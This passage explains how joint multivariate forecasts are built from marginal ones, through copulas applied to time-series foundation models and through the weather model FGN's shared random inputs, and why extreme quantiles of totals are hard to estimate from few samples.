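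*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a simple copula helps, using forecasts from Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 tasks with several related series. Every method used the same values for each series and time step and differed only in how it combined them into paths. With 100 paths, a copula based on past correlations improved a score for dependence over time by 21.6% and a score for dependence between series by 4.7%. The energy score, which measures the whole joint forecast, improved by only 2.5%.

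Independent draws are a weak baseline for series that change gradually, and assuming strong persistence achieved much of the gain from modelling dependence over time. The gain from modelling dependence between series was less reliable, appearing on 11 of the 14 datasets. Choi and colleagues also caution that past correlations may not last and that better scores don't establish better decisions. They warn that their copula can misrepresent how extremes occur together, which matters to a planner worried about simultaneous shortages.

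A network can also learn to produce joint samples itself. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained FGN, a global weather model from Google DeepMind, on the CRPS at each location separately, a loss that doesn't reward realistic maps. For each sample, FGN draws 32 random numbers and uses them to adjust the network's layers in the same way everywhere on the globe. Because all locations share these few numbers, FGN can't easily vary each place independently, so its samples tend to form coherent weather patterns.

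FGN made better joint forecasts than GenCast, an earlier model trained on whole maps, in most of the cases Alet and colleagues examined. This is consistent with the proof by Perez-Diaz and colleagues, because the separate distributions still allow many joint forecasts, but the network's design makes realistic ones more likely. The design may work less well for hospitals or products, which aren't linked by physics as neighbouring places are.

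Like DeepAR, FGN needs many samples to estimate extreme quantiles. Alet and colleagues evaluated it with 56, so only the top three lie above the 0.95 quantile of any total. A blood bank that needs that quantile every day for the same group of hospitals would probably do better to train a model on the total. If it uses samples, it should check them against past totals, because accurate forecasts for each hospital don't guarantee accurate coverage of the total.
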